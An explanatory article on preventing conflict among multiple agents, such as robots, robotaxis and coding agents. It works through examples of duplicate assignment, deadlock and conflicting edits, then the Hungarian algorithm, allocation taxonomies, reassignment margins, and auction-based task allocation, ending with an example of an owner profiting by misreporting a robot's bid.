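# Preventing conflict between AI agents: external task allocation and learned coordination

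## What conflict between agents is, and two ways to prevent it

A multi-agent system is a set of independent decision-makers that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless taxis in a city, and AI programs that write parts of the same software. Conflict arises when choices that make sense individually are incompatible or wasteful together. For example, two robots may cross a warehouse for the same box, so one of them makes the trip for nothing. Engineers prevent this in two main ways. They can use a mechanism outside the agents to assign tasks, or they can train the agents to divide the work without one.

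An agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more widely, to include people, satellites and the separate fingers of a robot hand. A task is a piece of work with a recognizable end, such as delivering a parcel or fixing a bug. Some tasks need several agents at once, but many need exactly one. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. A programmer may write the policy by hand, but in many current systems it is a trained neural network.

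An allocation layer is a mechanism outside the agents that assigns tasks to them. A single computer, program or model that runs this layer is called the coordinator. In learned coordination, the agents learn to divide the work through training, and no separate mechanism assigns tasks.

Agents can conflict even when none of them is hostile or selfish. In *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999) traced one class of conflicts to scarce resources and to tasks that depend on each other, and noted that agents with fully independent tasks have nothing to coordinate. Agents that share a goal may still get in each other's way when they all need to use the same doorway or edit the only copy of a file.

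### Three kinds of conflict

Duplicate assignment, in which two or more agents pursue a task that needs only one, is the easiest kind of conflict to count. *Coordination Matters* (2026) describes STAT, a test environment for trained teams, where a duplicate occurs whenever several agents select the same task at the same time step. The agent nearest to the task keeps it, with ties broken by agent number, and the others stay idle for that step. STAT records each duplicate separately from the team's score because two teams can earn similar scores while one wastes far more of its agents' time.

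Agents can also block each other in shared space, even if their tasks are entirely different, when they need the same stretch of floor or road at the same moment. Sun and colleagues distinguish two forms of blocking. In a deadlock, agents stop for good before they reach their goals. In a livelock, they can still move, but they keep getting in each other's way and make no further progress.

Agents already conflict on city streets. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reported that three driverless Waymo taxis blocked a residential street on December 6, 2025. According to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, two of them had touched at low speed while turning around on a dead-end street. The third, coming downhill, could not get past. All three cars belonged to one company, so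 sharing an operator evidently does not rule out a jam.

Cars from different makers have even less information to coordinate with. Herger (2026), in the blog post *First Robotaxi Triell*, describes a video of a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing off. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) describes the same kind of standoff on a narrow street in Austin with parked cars on both sides. By that account, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed to make room, and repeated movements back and forth did not clear the street, which is closer to livelock than to deadlock. The evidence is bystanders' video and a reposted news item, so nobody outside the companies can say why each car moved as it did. According to the report, though, each car ran its own company's software and had no way to negotiate with the others about who should go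 first.

Inconsistent changes to shared work are the third kind, and they matter most for software. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two cases that database engineers have known for decades. In a lost update, two agents copy the same file, each improves a different part, and whichever saves last erases the other's work without warning. In a stale read, one agent looks up a function's name and starts writing code that uses it. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function, and the new code fails. Yang and colleagues argue that agents built on large language models are unusually exposed to both problems because they may reason for seconds or minutes between reading a file and changing it, while the change itself takes milliseconds. While an agent reasons, other agents can make its information out of date.

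Edits can conflict even when they touch different files. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives the example of a shop program that must apply a discount exactly once. Either the pricing module or the checkout module could apply it, but at the start neither does, and the receipts have an unrelated fault. Suppose the program's error score is 2 if the discount is applied zero times or twice, plus 1 if the receipts are faulty, so it starts at 3. Three agents each fix one module. Tested alone, the pricing and checkout edits each lower the score by 2 and the receipt edit lowers it by 1, a total of 5. Together they lower it by only 1, because the program now applies the discount twice. Leaving out the checkout edit brings the score to 0.

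Li and colleagues then gave repair tasks of this sort to language-model agents. In 11 of 28 runs, the agents' first edits conflicted. Merging all the edits solved none of those 11 runs but solved the other 17. A coordinator that tested each edit separately and used a map of which modules interact solved all 28. A single agent working alone also solved all 28. The tasks had only three modules each, and Li and colleagues designed six of the seven tasks so that two modules could do the same job.

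A good division of tasks does not remove all three kinds of conflict at once. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) points out that agents with separate tasks sometimes still have to edit the same file, for instance when each writes a different function in a shared module. If each agent works on a private copy, the merged program can fail in a way that neither copy does.

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured duplicates and conflicting edits separately in a simulation of 32 simple scripted agents drawing from an abstract pool of tasks. With no coordination, 78% of completions repeated a finished task, and agents overwrote one another's records 410 times. When each agent had to take a temporary lock on a task before starting it, overwrites fell to 138, but 64% of completions were still repeats, because a lock stops two agents from working on a task at the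 same time but doesn't stop one from redoing it later. Repeats fell to zero only when agents could also consult a shared record of finished tasks, though 48 overwrites remained. The sizes of these effects would surely differ for real coding agents on real code, but the separation between the two kinds of conflict does not depend on them.

The three kinds do not cover every conflict. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds incompatible plans, outdated memories and differing readings of what the user wanted. Some of these are better seen as causes of conflict than as separate kinds, because an agent with an outdated memory of who is doing what will probably duplicate a task or overwrite a file.

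### When every agent is correct alone

In many of these cases no agent has malfunctioned. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put this into a definition. They start from a specification, a condition that a behavior either meets or fails. Write F for the specification, π₁ to πₙ for the policies of the individual agents, and π for the joint policy, that is, what the agents do when they act together. The system has an emergent property when

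F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

The sign ∧ means "and". The left-hand side is true if the group meets the specification, and the right-hand side is true if every agent meets it separately. In a conflict, every agent meets the specification separately but the group does not. The inequality also covers the opposite case, in which the group succeeds although some member would fail alone, but that is not conflict.

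Altmann and colleagues trace the gap to the way people build such systems. A designer has a global aim, such as collecting all the coins on a board in as few steps as possible. No single agent can carry out that aim, so the designer approximates it by giving each agent an individual aim, such as walking to the nearest coin without wasting steps. Turning each individual aim into a working policy adds a second approximation, because training and programming are imperfect. Better training can reduce the error from the second approximation but not the first, so even a perfectly trained agent will pursue a slightly wrong aim.

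Altmann and colleagues demonstrated this with two types of agent in two gridworlds, small boards of squares on which agents move up, down, left or right. An agent lost 1 point for each step and gained 50 for each target. The planners computed a short route over the map. The trained agents learned by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by reward, and observed only their own position and that of the nearest target. Neither type took the other agent into account. The trained agents learned separately and met only afterwards, much as machines from different vendors would in a factory.

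The first board has coins along a quarter circle and two agents that should collect them together. The left agent starts equally far from the upper-left coin and the lower-right coin, so its choice between them is arbitrary. If it heads for the lower right, the other agent, which is four steps closer, gets there first. The same thing happens at each coin after that, so the left agent follows its partner around the arc and collects nothing. In Altmann and colleagues' five-coin example, this takes 20 steps, the same number the leading agent would have needed alone.

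They stopped the chase differently for each type of agent. For the planners, they changed the penalty for each step to 0.55 points plus 0.05 times the row number, which was enough to break the tie in favor of the upper coin. For the trained agents, they changed the observation. When another agent stood on the path to a coin, they added the distance to that agent to the coin's apparent distance, which in the example made the lower coin look four steps farther away. In both cases, the left agent went up and took two coins while its partner took three.

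To test whether this held for other arrangements, Altmann and colleagues placed between 2 and 12 coins at random along the arc, 20 times. Chasing appeared in 15 of the 20 arrangements with both types of agent, so it was not specific to the original layout. The remedies saved at least four steps on average. One of the ten training runs failed to converge on a usable policy, and they left it out of the evaluation. They also note that if two paths to the same coin cross only just before the coin, the extra distance in the changed observation comes into play too late to prevent a wasted trip.

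In the second board, a single door connects two rooms. Each agent has a target in the other's room, and both start equally far from the door. Each takes its shortest path, which would be correct if it were alone. They arrive at the door together and block each other until the run ends at its 30-step limit, so neither reaches its target.

A simple slope in the costs did not break this deadlock for the planners, so Altmann and colleagues warped the costs across the whole board until one agent's lowest-cost path curved around the middle of its room and reached the door later. The planners then reached both targets in 16.8 steps on average. For the trained agents, Altmann and colleagues added a detour target. When both agents were equally far from their goals, one had to visit an extra square first, which added two steps to its path and let the other through. The pair finished in 13 steps, but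 training converged in only six of ten runs. Altmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the method needs better training algorithms.

Altmann and colleagues call these toy cases. Each has two agents, a fixed map and a conflict that the designers set up on purpose. They show that conflict can arise when no part is faulty, but they are little evidence of how often it does so in a warehouse. None of the remedies uses central assignment. Each agent still follows its own policy, and no coordinator tells the left agent which coin to take or gives either agent priority at the door. The agents lacked knowledge of the pair, and the designers supplied it by adjusting the costs or the observations after watching the pair fail, which they can't do for a failure they haven't seen.

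An allocation layer could have prevented conflict on the coin board just by giving each agent its own coins. At the door, each agent already had its own target, and reassigning targets would not have helped while both agents still had to change rooms. Somebody or some rule would have had to allocate turns at the door.

### One place or many, written or learned

These remedies differ in two independent ways. A running system can make decisions in one place or in many, and its decision rule can come from people or from training. A centralized system can therefore use a learned rule, though discussions of these remedies often treat "centralized" and "learned" as opposites.

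| | People wrote the rule | Training produced the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One place decides | Optimal matching: a coordinator computes the best overall pairing of agents with tasks | Learned dispatcher: a trained network hands out tasks to the agents |
| Many places decide | Consensus auction: agents exchange bids and all apply the same rules to agree on the winners | CTDE team: agents that trained together each act on their own observations |

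A bid is a number an agent reports to show how well it could do a task or how few resources it would need. CTDE stands for centralized training, decentralized execution, a name that has probably caused some of the confusion. During training, the learning algorithm can use information about the whole team, but no central controller directs the agents once they are at work.

Three of the four examples are allocation layers, and only the CTDE team is learned coordination. A consensus auction has no coordinator, but it is an allocation layer because its rules are separate from the policies the agents use to carry out their tasks. A learned dispatcher is also an allocation layer, even though it is trained. The agents on Altmann and colleagues' boards had no allocation layer. The trained agents each made their own decisions using a learned rule, as agents in a CTDE team do, but they learned independently.

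Each question bears on different risks. Where decisions happen mostly determines whether the system has a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops everything. If one machine assigns all the tasks and it goes down, the system stops whether the machine's rule was written or learned. Where the rule came from mostly determines whether a person can read it and predict what it will do.

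Wagner and colleagues observed that a central planner could in principle prevent all conflict if it knew every agent's abilities, constraints and goals, but that such a planner may be undesirable or impossible. Sun and colleagues compare approaches to resolving conflicts safely and find a weakness in each. For central solvers, the number of possible combinations explodes as the team grows. Written rules that agents apply separately are hard to make optimal for every case. Learned policies that agents run separately are still immature, and agents that use them for path-finding continue to collide with other agents and even with fixed obstacles.

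The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. A study that compares optimal matching with a CTDE team changes both where decisions are made and where the rule comes from. If the trained team copes better when a radio link fails, the reason may simply be that it has no central decision-maker, in which case a consensus auction might have coped just as well.

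## One coordinator computes the assignment

The most direct allocation layer is a single coordinator. It lists the open tasks, collects each agent's cost for each task, computes the pairing of agents and tasks with the lowest total cost, and sends each agent its assignment. It repeats these steps whenever a task arrives, an agent breaks down, or a cost changes.

*Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (Dahlquist, Velhal and Nikolakopoulos, 2026) describes a current version of this approach, tested on simulated robots. Every five time steps, the coordinator announces the open tasks, the robots plan paths and send back costs, and the coordinator computes the best allocation. The robots report only total costs, so the coordinator doesn't need their positions or estimation methods.

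In a small example, the coordinator assigns three robots, R1, R2 and R3, to three tasks, A, B and C. The entries are costs, such as minutes of travel.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| R2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| R3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

If each robot chooses alone, all three go to A, which has the lowest number in every row, and nobody does B or C. A greedy algorithm prevents this by picking the robot and task with the lowest number in the whole table, setting both aside, and repeating. It gives A to R1 for 1 and C to R3 for 5, which leaves R2 with B for 6, a total of 12. No task is duplicated, but another assignment has a lower total. If R1 does B, R2 does A and R3 does C, the total is 2 + 2 + 5 = 9, because R1's number rises by only 1 while R2's falls by 4.

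Finding the cheapest such pairing is the linear assignment problem. Write cᵢⱼ for the cost of robot i doing task j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the coordinator gives task j to robot i and 0 if it does not. With equal numbers of robots and tasks, the coordinator must

minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every robot i

Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j

xᵢⱼ ∈ {0, 1}

The first constraint gives each robot exactly one task, and the second gives each task exactly one robot, which rules out duplicate assignment. If there are more robots than tasks, the coordinator can add dummy tasks that contribute nothing to the objective, and a robot that receives one stays idle.

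Gerkey and Matarić (2004) state the same problem as maximizing total utility in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*. A robot's utility for a task is the expected quality of its work minus the expected cost, or zero if it can't do the task or the cost would exceed the quality. If every task in the example is worth 10, the greedy assignment has a total utility of 18 and the best one has 21.

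For utilities, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least half of the best total. There is no such guarantee for costs. If R2's cost for B were 600 instead of 6, the greedy assignment would cost 606 and the best would still cost 9. Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that greedy assignment works extremely well on typical robot problems, and most of the robot systems they analyzed used it or a close variant. But they saw little reason to use it in small teams, because computing the optimum was already fast enough.

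### The Hungarian algorithm, step by step

A coordinator could check all six possible assignments for three robots, but 20 robots have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Harold Kuhn published a much faster method in 1955 and called it the Hungarian method because it built on the work of two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry.

Subtracting the same number from every entry in a row of the table lowers the total of every complete assignment by that number, because each assignment uses exactly one entry from that row. The best assignment therefore stays the best, and the same holds for columns. The algorithm keeps subtracting until it can pick a complete assignment made only of zeros.

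It starts by subtracting the smallest entry in each row, here 1, 2 and 3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| R2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| R3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

All the zeros are in column A, which reflects the original conflict over A. Next, the algorithm subtracts the smallest entry in each column (0, 1 and 2).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| R2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| R3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

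R2's only zero is now under A, so R2 takes A. That leaves B for R1 and C for R3. In the original table these three entries add up to 9. The subtractions also add up to 9 (1 + 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 2), and no remaining entry is negative, so the coordinator's calculation also proves that no assignment can have a lower total.

Two rounds of subtraction don't always produce enough zeros. Suppose task C were closer to R1 and cost it 2 instead of 9. After the same two steps, the rows would be (0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 5) and (0, 3, 1). R2 and R3 would each have only one zero, both under A.

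The algorithm then covers all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. Here it needs two, one through row R1 and one through column A. If there are fewer lines than robots, the zeros don't yet allow a complete assignment. The smallest uncovered entry is 1, R3's entry for C. The algorithm subtracts 1 from every uncovered entry and adds 1 where the lines cross, which leaves the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 2, 0). R2 can now take A, R3 can take C and R1 can take B, for a total of 9 again. In a larger table, the algorithm may have to repeat the covering step many times.

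Gerkey and Matarić give the running time for m robots and n tasks as O(mn²), so doubling both numbers multiplies the time by up to about eight. On a 700-megahertz Pentium III, their program solved tables with tens of robots in under a millisecond and tables with 300 robots in under a second. Computing the assignment is therefore rarely the bottleneck in a fleet of ordinary size.

Collecting the table takes more communication because n robots with n tasks must report n² costs. An auction can solve the same problem using prices, usually with far fewer messages, but Gerkey and Matarić judged the central method better for teams of fewer than about 200 robots.

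### Easy and hard allocation problems

Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by three distinctions. Single-task robots (ST) do one task at a time, while multi-task robots (MT) can do several at once. Single-robot tasks (SR) need exactly one robot, while multi-robot tasks (MR) need a group. In instantaneous assignment (IA), the coordinator assigns tasks only for the present moment, while in time-extended assignment (TA), it knows enough about future tasks to plan a schedule. The three-robot example is ST-SR-IA, the easiest kind of allocation problem.

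| Class | What the coordinator must solve | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | Linear assignment | Polynomial time |
| ST-SR-TA | A schedule of tasks for each robot | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-IA | Splitting the robots into groups, one per task | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-TA | Groups and schedules together | Strongly NP-hard |
| MT-SR-IA and MT-SR-TA | The two ST-MR problems with robots and tasks interchanged | Strongly NP-hard |
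| MT-MR-IA | Choosing groups that may share robots | Strongly NP-hard |
| MT-MR-TA | Overlapping groups with schedules | Strongly NP-hard |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when all the costs are small whole numbers.

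Scheduling shows the change most clearly. Suppose a coordinator must divide five tasks, which take 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 minutes, between two identical robots so as to minimize the makespan, the time until the last task is finished. Giving the longest remaining task to whichever robot has less work produces a makespan of 17 minutes. The best split, 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, takes 15 minutes. Finding it requires dividing the list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is the NP-complete problem PARTITION. According to Gerkey and Matarić, Parker used PARTITION in 1995 to prove that minimizing the makespan of a robot team is hard.

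Assigning tasks to groups is hard for a different reason. A group's usefulness need not be the sum of its members' usefulness. If a task needs a gripper, ten robots without one are useless. The coordinator may need a separate value for every possible group, and 20 robots can form more than a million groups. Restricting the problem can make it easier. *Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aziz, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where each task needs a minimum number of robots and the coordinator wants to complete as many tasks as possible within a budget. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for some versions and approximations for others.

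NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and engineers routinely solve many NP-hard problems well enough. Airlines face a version of the grouping problem when they schedule crews. Gerkey and Matarić note that approximation methods from crew scheduling handled problems with hundreds of rows and columns within tens of seconds on mid-1990s workstations. For ST-SR-TA, they suggest solving the first round of assignments optimally, then giving each remaining task to the best available robot as robots become free.

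Dahlquist and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by limiting the options sent to the coordinator. Their robots can take several tasks in a row, and each ordered list of tasks, or bundle, has its own cost. With 50 tasks there are 117,600 possible bundles of three and about 11 billion of six. Each robot shortlists bundles using straight-line distances, which are quick to compute, then plans real paths for the 1,500 most promising and reports their costs. With four robots and 50 tasks, this reduced the time to finish all the tasks by about 14 to 18% on average, compared with a greedy baseline in which robots considered only their six nearest tasks. The gain came mostly from giving a cluster of neighboring tasks to one robot, and it was measured in simulation, with robots modeled as moving points.

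Gerkey and Matarić also assume in their classes that tasks are independent, which they call a strong assumption. But a robot exploring a building travels less distance to reach a room if its previous stop was next door. Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, found that such dependencies had become too important to leave out, and based a new taxonomy, iTax, on them.

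iTax has four levels of dependence. At the lowest, the value of a robot doing a task depends on nothing else, as in the three-robot table. At the second, it depends on what else the same robot does, as in the building. At the third, it also depends on what other robots do, for example when one must open a door before another can enter. At the highest level, a job can be broken into tasks in more than one way, and the best breakdown depends on which robots will do the parts. The shop program that must apply its discount exactly once has a dependence of the third kind: an edit to the checkout module helps only if nobody makes the matching edit to the pricing module. A table with one number for each agent and task cannot express that.

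### What the assignment depends on

The assignment is guaranteed to be optimal only if the costs in the table are accurate. Suppose a pallet blocks the aisle to B and raises R1's true cost to 6, while the coordinator's table still lists 2. The coordinator sends R1 to B as before, and the true total cost is 13. With the correct figure, it would have sent R1 to A and R2 to B, for a total of 12. Gerkey and Matarić say that sensor noise and changes in the environment make every estimate inexact, and by "optimal" they mean only the best result possible with the information in the system.

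Even if the costs in the table are wrong, the constraints still give each task to one robot, so a coordinator with poor estimates wastes travel but doesn't send three robots to A. Leaving a cost out of the table can do more damage. Gerkey and Matarić warn that when something affects the team's performance but not the robots' estimates, the effects can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". Congestion is an example, because the time a robot needs on a road depends on how many others the coordinator sends down it.

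Better estimates also take longer to compute, and the world may change in the meantime. But a coordinator can't always rely on quick estimates. In Dahlquist and colleagues' tunnel map, two points on either side of a rock wall may be close in a straight line but far apart by any usable route.

The agents must also follow their orders. The coordinator assigns R1 to B, which costs it 2, but R1 would rather do A, which costs it 1. If R1 ignores the coordinator and goes to A, it duplicates R2's work and nobody does B. Obedience is a reasonable assumption for a fleet with one owner, but much less so for agents with different owners. Such agents may also gain by misreporting their costs. If the coordinator goes down, the agents get no new orders.

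Finally, the coordinator needs a list of the tasks, since the table has one column for each, and the agents must be able to estimate each task's cost in advance. Parcel delivery fits these requirements well. In a search of an unknown building, the robots discover many of the tasks only while doing others, so the coordinator has to add columns as it goes.

### Reassignment and commitment

When tasks arrive one at a time, a coordinator that gives each task to the best free robot and never reassigns robots can do badly. Suppose A arrives first and gets R1, the best robot for it. When B arrives, the best free robot is R2, at 6, and C then goes to R3, for a total of 12. If B had arrived before A, the same rule would have produced a lower total of 9. Gerkey and Matarić report that this rule always achieves at least a third of the utility possible with full foresight, and that no method can guarantee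 more without either reassignment or a forecast of future tasks. A coordinator that can reassign robots can move R1 to B as soon as B appears and give A to R2.

Designers choose how often a system reconsiders its task assignments. Among the systems Gerkey and Matarić compare, one reassigned tasks every second and another only when a new task appeared. Robot soccer teams typically reconsidered their roles about ten times a second.

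Frequent reassignment can make agents switch back and forth between tasks when two assignments are almost equally good. Suppose R1's true cost for B is 5 because of traffic in the aisle. The old optimum now has a total cost of 12, the same as giving A to R1 and B to R2. If the coordinator's estimate of R1's cost for B alternates between 4.9 and 5.1, its estimate for the old optimum alternates between 11.9 and 12.1. R1 and R2 then swap tasks every round, and each may keep turning around without reaching either task.

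Progress usually prevents this switching, because a robot that moves toward its task lowers its remaining cost and makes its current assignment look better. Switching starts when the errors are larger than the progress between rounds. At ten rounds a second, a robot covers very little ground before the next decision, so shortening the interval can make the switching worse.

*Lower Bounds for Dynamic Distributed Task Allocation* (2020) measures this kind of disruption by the switching cost, the number of agents that change tasks when the demand for work changes. In the example, two robots switch in every round although the demand has not changed.

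A common remedy is to require a margin. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) proposes such a rule for an agent that keeps revising its path: a new plan replaces the current one only if

c(new) ≤ c(current) − Δ

where Δ is the smallest saving worth a change. With Δ = 0.5, the apparent saving of 0.1 never triggers a swap between R1 and R2.

*Eureka* (2026), which concerns systems of AI agents for scientific research that change their own organization, gives the mathematics behind the margin. If a system switches in both directions at the same threshold, and the true signal sits exactly there, any estimation error, however small, can make it switch at every step. The cure is to separate the two thresholds by a gap g that is more than twice the largest error η, an arrangement known as hysteresis. The number of switches is then at most

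1 + V / (g − 2η)

where V is the total distance the true signal moves up and down. For R1 and R2, the signal is the difference in cost between the two assignments. A margin of 0.5 in each direction makes the gap 1, and the largest error is 0.1. If the true difference moves by a total of 2 during a shift, the robots swap at most three times. A wider gap would reduce that further, but it would also delay the response to a real change.

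*The Irrational Machine* adds a period of commitment, during which the agent carries out the first few steps of an accepted plan without reconsidering. Three things can end this period early: a predicted safety risk, a new observation that invalidates the plan, or a saving of at least βΔ, where the designer sets β above 1. If the aisle closed altogether and R1's cost for B rose to 9, the current assignment would cost 16 and the alternative 12. The saving of 4 is eight times the margin Δ, so if β were 2, the coordinator would switch to the alternative immediately.

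Other commitment rules can lock in a bad assignment. Gerkey and Matarić describe a robot soccer team that limited role-swapping partly by requiring that both robots gain from an exchange. In the original table, such a rule would keep the greedy assignment forever. R2 would gain by trading B for A, but R1 would lose 1, so the trade would not happen even though it would save the team 3.

A coordinator can also penalize changes to the plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) recommends penalizing each revision for how much of the plan it alters, at a rate that reflects the actual harm from the disruption. In an assignment table, the coordinator can do this by adding a small penalty, say 0.25, to every entry except the three in the current assignment. A swap between two robots must then reduce the original total by more than 0.5, and a rotation among all three must reduce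 it by more than 0.75. The result is still a linear assignment problem, so the Hungarian algorithm solves it as before.

According to the same paper, the penalty for revising plans will matter more as planning becomes easier. Agents without this penalty will replan after nearly every disturbance, because each new plan is optimal by their own measure. The burden falls on the people who have to approve the new plans and on other agents that had coordinated with the old ones.

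## Auctions, and agents that bid untruthfully

A coordinator that computes every cost itself needs up-to-date information about each agent's position, battery charge, tools and workload. The agents usually have better information about themselves, so the coordinator can instead ask each one for a bid, as in Dahlquist and colleagues' simulation, and base the assignment on the replies. Bids also suit agents with different owners, who may not want to reveal how their machines work. But the assignment then depends on numbers that the agents may misreport, by mistake or on purpose.

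### The Contract Net Protocol

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, treated the distribution of tasks as a negotiation between nodes that have tasks and nodes that may be able to do them. The node with the task is the manager, and the node that ends up doing it is the contractor. They exchange messages in four steps:

1. The manager announces the task to agents that might be able to do it and asks for proposals.
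2. Each agent replies with a bid or declines.
3. The manager picks the best bid, sends that agent an acceptance and sends the others rejections.
4. The contractor does the task and reports the result. If it can't finish, it sends a cancellation, and the manager can announce the task again.

No agent has a fixed role, so a contractor can split its task and manage the parts. Smith (1980), in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework*, called the process mutual selection because information passes in both directions. Agents choose which announcements to answer, and the manager chooses among the answers.

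The protocol prevents duplicate assignment if each task has only one manager, but it doesn't guarantee a good assignment. In the three-robot example, a manager that announces A first ends up with the greedy assignment, which totals 12 instead of 9.

The manager also gets no bids if every suitable agent is busy, so a common variant of the protocol lets busy agents bid and say when they will be free. The original protocol has no penalty for cancelling, so a selfish agent can bid for every task, keep the most profitable one and cancel the rest. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension in which the manager and contractor agree in advance on what the contractor pays if it backs out.

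### An auction that finds the best assignment

In the Contract Net, an award is normally final. Dimitri Bertsekas's auction algorithm of 1979 lets agents outbid each other, and this is enough to solve the linear assignment problem. Each task has a price, which starts at zero. A robot without a task subtracts the current prices from its values and takes the task with the highest net value, even if another robot holds it. It then raises that task's price by

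γ = best net value − second-best net value + ε

where ε is a small positive number. A robot that loses its task bids again, and the algorithm stops when every robot has a task. According to *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020), this is the largest increase that still leaves the bidder within ε of its best available net value.

In the three-robot example, let each value be 10 minus the cost. R1 then values A, B and C at 9, 8 and 1, R2 at 8, 4 and 2, and R3 at 7, 3 and 5. With ε = 0.25, the auction ends after four bids.

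| Bidder | Net values of A, B, C | Task taken | Increase | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9, 8, 1 | A | 1 + 0.25 | A: 1.25 |
| R2 | 6.75, 4, 2 | A, from R1 | 2.75 + 0.25 | A: 4.25 |
| R3 | 2.75, 3, 5 | C | 2 + 0.25 | C: 2.25 |
| R1 | 4.75, 8, −1.25 | B | 3.25 + 0.25 | B: 3.50 |

R1 ends with B, R2 with A and R3 with C. This assignment is optimal, with a total value of 21 and a total cost of 9, and the auction reached it without anyone having to compare whole assignments. R2's bid made A too expensive for R1, whose second choice was almost as good.

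With n robots and n tasks, the final total value is at most nε below the best possible. At the final prices, no robot can gain more than ε by switching tasks, so the robots' net values in any other assignment total at most nε more. Both assignments use every task once, so the prices cancel and the same limit holds for the original values. In the example, nε is 0.75 and all the values are whole numbers, so any shortfall would be at least 1 and the final total must be the best possible. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (2023) gives the general condition that, with whole-number values, the result is exactly optimal if ε is below 1/n.

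Without ε the auction can stall. If a robot's two best tasks are equally good, its bid doesn't raise the price, and robots can take the same tasks from each other forever. A positive ε ensures progress, but progress may be slow. Suppose three robots each value A and B at 10 and C at 0. With ε = 0.25, it takes about 40 bids for the prices of A and B to rise enough that one robot settles for C. Such price wars are common when values vary widely and each agent can do only a few of the tasks. A smaller ε improves the optimality guarantee but makes price wars longer.

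The prices in this algorithm are only bookkeeping, and the guarantee depends on every robot following the bidding rule. Someone must also keep the price list, although agents can run auctions without an auctioneer by passing bids among themselves.

### One task at a time, or in bundles

Robots that can do several tasks in a row need a different kind of auction, because the cost of one task depends on which others the robot already has. In each round of a sequential single-item auction, every robot bids on every open task. Its bid is the extra cost of adding that task to its current list. The robot with the lowest bid wins that task.

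Suppose R1 stands at the start of a corridor and R2 stands 9 meters along it. One parcel, P, lies at 5 meters and another, Q, at 14. In the first round, R1 bids 5 for P and 14 for Q, and R2 bids 4 for P and 5 for Q. R2 wins P with the bid of 4. Adding Q would lengthen R2's trip by 9 meters, which is less than R1's bid of 14, so R2 wins both parcels and walks 13 meters. If R1 had fetched P and R2 had fetched Q, they would have walked 10 meters in total.

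In 2005, Lagoudakis and colleagues proved that this loss is limited on a known map, where robots that bid in this way travel at most twice the optimal total distance. The proof assumes that the robots bid truthfully. If selfish bidders each want only one item, a series of first-price auctions, in which winners pay their bids, achieves at least half of the best total value once no bidder can gain by changing its strategy. If bidders want several items, the loss can be unlimited.

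The order in which tasks are sold can change the team's total cost. *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) proposes selling the task with the largest regret first. A task's regret is how much higher the team's cost would be if the second-best agent did the task instead of the best one. In the corridor, P has a regret of 1 and Q a regret of 9, so the auction sells Q first. R2 wins Q for 5, R1 then wins P for 5, and the total is 10. The rule would also find the optimum in the three-robot table, because it sells B first.

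A combinatorial auction lets agents bid on bundles of tasks, so a robot can indicate that Q is a short trip only if it doesn't also have to fetch P. In the corridor, R2 would bid 4 for P, 5 for Q and 13 for both, and the auctioneer would find the 10-meter solution immediately. But the number of possible bundles doubles with each additional task. Even if each agent bids on only a few, the auctioneer must choose the set of non-overlapping bids with the best total, an NP-hard problem known as weighted set packing.

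Koenig, Tovey and colleagues propose a compromise in *Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control*: auctions that assign a fixed number of additional tasks, say two or three, in each round. Each agent then needs only a constant number of bids per round, and the time to pick winners grows in proportion to the number of agents, regardless of the number of tasks.

### When a false bid pays

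Suppose that R1, R2 and R3 have different owners. Each owner receives 10 for a completed task and bears its robot's costs, and the coordinator minimizes the total reported cost. If everyone is honest, R1 gets B and makes a profit of 8, but it would make 9 from A. So R1 reports that B would cost it 6 instead of 2, as if the pallet were blocking the aisle again. The coordinator can't distinguish this from an honest report, so it gives A to R1 and B to R2. R1's profit rises by 1, R2's falls by 4, and the true total cost rises from 9 to 12.

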